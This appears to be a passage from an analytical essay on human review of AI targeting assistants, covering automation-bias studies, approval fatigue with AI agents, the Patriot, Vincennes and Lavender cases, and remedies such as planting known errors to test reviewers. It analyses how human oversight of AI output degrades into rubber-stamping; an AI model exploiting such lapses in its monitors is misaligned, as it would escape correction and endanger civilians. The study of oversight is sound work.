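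Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated security setting, and let them change their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than no course would. However, the study surveyed the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

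Adding a person doesn't always improve a decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them lowered performance in decision tasks but raised it in creative ones. It also lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, and raised it when the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean making a system look safe by mentioning a human in the loop. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

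An army can apply this test by measuring how well officers judge targets without the assistant. But the average result may be too pessimistic for Example B, because an officer who can only approve or reject nominations can't add a wrong target to the list. The officer can still reject a real target, which usually does less harm than hitting a house.

AI agents make checking harder because they take many steps and may ask for approval at several of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite a study of experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them, because people stop doing the underlying work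 themselves.

Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its evidence is users' own reports. A critic could reply that people will learn to handle agents as they learned to handle search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The practical lesson for a targeting officer is to spend some shifts developing targets without the assistant, because otherwise the army may soon have nobody who can recognise a good nomination.

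### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board concluded that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

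Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board said about a minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives a figure of less than ten seconds, citing the Patriot specialist John Hawley. A minute might be long enough to look for contrary evidence, but ten seconds probably isn't.

The Army then put its launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The tactical director had ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the change automatically started an engagement. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The added step therefore did not ensure that a person had decided to fire.

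In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made almost the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews. On 3 July 1988, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew mistook an airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired.

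Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The investigation blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. The displays made this easier, because they gave the airliner's altitude as a number without clearly showing whether it was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays and also held Iran partly to blame for letting an airliner fly over a battle. These were the American military's judgements on its own ship, so they may have been lenient.

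Telling crews to distrust computers might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made the *Vincennes* crew even more likely to ignore correct data. A better screen would put conflicting evidence where the crew can't miss it. For Example B, this could mean showing "command post" beside a photograph of a playground, so the officer doesn't have to open another program to see the photograph.

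### Twenty seconds a target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to the article, officers often checked only that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

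The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and may not describe every unit or every month of the war. But the denial mostly concerns what the rules required, and an analyst required to make an independent examination could still rush it. Küsters and Conradie quote Jessica Dorsey, a professor at Utrecht University, who put the share of legitimate targets at about 90 per cent. That agrees with Abraham's figure, though it may come from the same reporting.

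Example B shows how a short check can miss wrong nominations. Suppose 20 of its 200 nominations in a shift are wrong, far more than the sample requirements allow. The catch rates below are invented, and the table assumes officers never reject a correct nomination.

| | Ten minutes each | Twenty seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time for 200 nominations | 33 hours | 67 minutes |
| Share of wrong nominations caught | 80% | 30% |
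| Wrong nominations caught | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 4 | 14 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 2.2% | 7.2% |

The slower check takes about 32 more hours of officers' time and stops ten more wrong nominations, which is a little over three hours for each one stopped. Most commanders would accept spending that time to avoid bombing a house. Six officers could do the work in one shift, with each reviewing for under six hours and spending the rest on breaks and other duties.

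Larger campaigns need more reviewers, but not an impossible number. Homeland Security News Wire reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Checking 1,000 nominated targets at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about six hours each for 28 officers. A force that can strike that many targets in a day would struggle to argue that it can't find 28 reviewers, even though qualified officers are scarce and some targets need far longer than ten minutes.

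Improving the assistant could achieve as much as slowing the officers down. If engineers cut wrong nominations from 20 to 5, the 20-second check would let through 3.5 on average, slightly fewer than the ten-minute check does now. This assumes that officers would still catch 30 per cent of the wrong nominations, which they probably wouldn't.

### Rare errors and shared evidence

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Someone who finds nothing in image after image learns that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer and stops looking sooner.

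Suppose engineers reduce Example B's wrong nominations from 20 a shift to 2, and the ten-minute check's catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent. One wrong nomination then gets through instead of four. The improved assistant would be safer even if the officers caught nothing, because only two would get through. But checking now takes 33 hours for each error caught. If the assistant met the sample requirement of 0.1 per cent for civilian sites, an officer who reviewed 40 nominations a shift would see one of those sites about every 25 shifts.

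A reviewer also can't catch an error that appears in every source they have. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong nominations come from reports the assistant misread, and the other 10 from an old database that lists a school as a barracks. An officer who reads the original reports might catch 80 per cent of the misreadings, but will catch none of the database errors if the only other evidence is that database. The officer would then catch 40 per cent of the errors overall, and 12 wrong nominations would get through.

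Adding a second officer helps catch only the misreadings. If two officers each catch 80 per cent of them independently, together they miss 4 per cent, or 0.4 of the 10. All 10 database errors still get through. The two signatures might even reassure the commander, who doesn't know that both officers consulted the same list.

Something like this may have happened at the school in Minab. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that outdated intelligence was the likely cause of the strike and that human operators had validated it with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. Küsters and Conradie instead consider it increasingly certain that Claude, used within the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, identified the school as a target. The official findings are unpublished, so neither account is established. On either account, an extra approval would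 have done little good unless the approver had newer information.

### Remedies and their limits

The most valuable remedy is independent evidence, and software can supply some of it. Bloomberg News reports that several targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. Software would then check people's data, rather than the usual reverse, and might catch a school that an old military database lists as a barracks. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could plant false entries to protect a real headquarters, so a mismatch should lead to closer review rather than automatic rejection of the target.

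Officers can also record their own assessment of a site before they see the assistant's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. It takes longer, but an army could do it for a random tenth of nominations to learn what its officers would conclude without the assistant.

Testers can check whether officers are paying attention by planting known errors among the nominations they review. If testers plant five errors per shift, officers see 100 over 20 shifts. If the officers catch 60, their catch rate on planted errors is about 60 per cent, give or take 10 points. That rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors they miss. If they correctly reject 12 real nominations a shift, there were probably about 20 wrong ones (12 ÷ 0.6), so about eight got through. Planting errors also makes wrong nominations less rare,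 which may keep officers alert.

The estimate fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Testers plant mistakes they have thought of, and an unfamiliar mistake may get past both the testers and the officers. Reviewers who examine strikes afterwards should report new kinds of error to the testers, who can then plant those too.

Refusal rates may be easier for a commander to collect, but they are easier to misread. In the table above, officers who take ten minutes refuse 8 per cent of nominations and those who take 20 seconds refuse 3 per cent. A fall from 8 to 3 per cent could mean that the officers are tired or that the assistant has improved. Planted errors help distinguish the two, because a tired officer will miss more of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether officers spend less time on each case while approving as many as before, and whether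 they still ask for more evidence when the stakes rise.

If superiors turn any of these numbers into a target, officers will learn to meet it. An officer who must refuse 8 per cent of nominations can meet the target by rejecting 16 good ones a shift. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. They suggest responding to missed test errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives officers less reason to hide fatigue than a mark on their record would.

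A workload cap gives officers enough time to review each case. An officer who reviews for six hours at ten minutes a case can check 36 nominations, so the software should send no more than that. The commander should decide which nominations take priority, because letting the assistant choose would give it more influence over the war. The commander should let old nominations expire, because some of those left waiting will be out of date by morning. Officers also need to know that no one will judge them by the number of targets they approve.

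All this needs staff, and the Pentagon has few people assigned to such work. KJZZ reported that four of the ten officials in GAO's survey said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles. GAO also found that the department was unlikely to fill the vacant posts in the division that helps teach those principles.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress adopt a much simpler rule, requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, if they notified Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

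The group argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time keeps helping until about seven seconds and helps less after that. It describes five seconds as the low end of the time that makes judgement possible, and accepts that officers also need training and a good display. Under the rule, a commander who wanted no human decision would need a waiver or an exclusion, whereas now the people who want a human decision often have to argue for it.

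The evidence for five seconds is weak. One of the studies behind it was a laboratory experiment on automated driving that measured how quickly people understood a traffic scene. Locating other cars is a different task from determining whether a building is a clinic, which an officer can't do by looking at its roof for seven seconds. The group itself says that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when operators have ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule.

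A minimum this short is most useful against a system that allows no time at all. It could help Example A's operator, who has 7 seconds to abort and would have only 5 if the video arrived 2 seconds late. It would not help in Example B, where an officer could meet it for all 200 nominations in under 17 minutes. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender is four times the minimum. A legislature that wanted real checks of targeting software would need to require evidence and a measured catch rate as well as time.

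### When a human step costs lives

A required pause can also get operators killed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 km in five seconds. If a ship's gun can hit it only within the last 2 km, a five-second pause leaves less than two seconds to fire. The crew may also refuse to fire at a real missile, or panic and shoot at something else, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

Whether approval saves more lives than it costs depends largely on how many threats and how many innocent aircraft are in the sky. Suppose that waiting for approval lets through one missile in 20 that the gun would have stopped. Suppose also that without approval, each friendly aircraft that passes has a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing fire, and that a human check prevents nine in ten of those mistakes. (These figures are invented.)

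| | Extra missile hits caused by waiting | Shots at friendly aircraft prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack: 40 missiles, 10 friendly passes | 2 | 0.009 |
| Quiet month: 1 missile, 1,000 friendly passes | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The crew should use the automatic mode during the heavy attack, and a person should approve each shot in the quiet month. The Patriots' situation in Iraq was much closer to the quiet month, with thousands of friendly sorties for every missile they engaged, but they were operated as if they were under the heavy attack.

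The proposed exclusion for "time-critical defensive systems" is therefore too broad if it applies to a type of weapon. The Patriot is defensive and its crew often has very little time, so the exclusion might well have covered the shootdowns that Americans for Responsible Innovation uses to argue for the rule. An exclusion should depend on the situation. For example, the crew could switch to automatic mode when several missiles approach, and the system could go back to requiring approval once they are gone. The screen should show both changes clearly, and no command that sounds like a preparation should fire a missile.

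This argument is a weak reason to drop approval for Example B. A ten-minute delay rarely matters when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. It can matter if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, so the commander could give such targets a faster queue with its own reviewers and a live video feed.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished revision of American joint targeting doctrine, reports that a new chapter expects today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to evolve into systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it. The chapter says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint publication changed, since the U.S. Air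 Force's own targeting doctrine now incorporates its updates, including 50 revised definitions.

The text also urges caution about relying on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the update came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future threats. A Pentagon official promised a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter describes future ones, but the official didn't defend the change either.

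If the army applied this vision to Example B, the assistant would send targets straight to strike units, and an officer would watch and step in when something looked wrong. This change would affect each purpose of the human decision differently.

**Catching errors** would suffer, but how much depends on how well officers check now. If they take ten minutes and catch 80 per cent, many more errors would get through. If they take 20 seconds and catch 30 per cent, a monitor with the same 20 seconds might do nearly as well, at least while watching. Suppose the monitor is busy elsewhere for a quarter of the shift. On average, 5 of the 20 wrong nominations would then go ahead unseen, and the monitor would miss 10.5 of the other 15, so about 16 would get through instead of 14.

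**The legal judgements** can move earlier only if someone is able to make them at that point. A commander who launches Example A can consider what one square is likely to contain over half an hour. But nobody can weigh in advance the harm to neighbours at every address that Example B might choose over several months. For such strikes, either a person still has to judge proportionality target by target, or the commander has to confine the system to places where the answer is clear.

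Commanders would remain formally responsible, because the doctrine makes them responsible for priorities, effects and timing within their area, whatever automated tool they use. But blaming them would be less fair, because they would have less say over individual strikes. The officer at the monitor could easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

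People who think **respect for the people targeted** requires someone to consider each case before killing would see this as the largest loss, because monitoring a stream of strikes gives each person even less attention than approving a list does. Others, who think respect mainly requires fewer wrongful deaths, would want to see the error rates first, and nobody has published any for such a system.

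**Keeping force under command** could still be possible after the change if the monitor knows the current orders and can stop everything at once. A ceasefire might take effect faster with one switch than with calls to 20 approving officers. But the danger of escalation would grow, because two opposing systems could exchange several rounds of strikes before a person on either side understood what had started them.

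The doctrine rejects **slowing action down** as a purpose of the human decision. It welcomes AI because AI will shorten the time between finding a target and striking it and "increase the tempo of operations". Legal experts told CNN that this speed raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to take part. One of them, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the choice to deciding how fast to run with scissors. A faster tempo can save a ship in missile defence, but an army needs a better reason than speed itself to act faster against a suspected command post in a town.

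**Public and allied trust** depends on whether officials describe the human role accurately. An ally that supplies intelligence to Example B would want to know whether the Pentagon's "critical operational decisions" include the decision to strike a particular building, and might withhold its reports until it got an answer.
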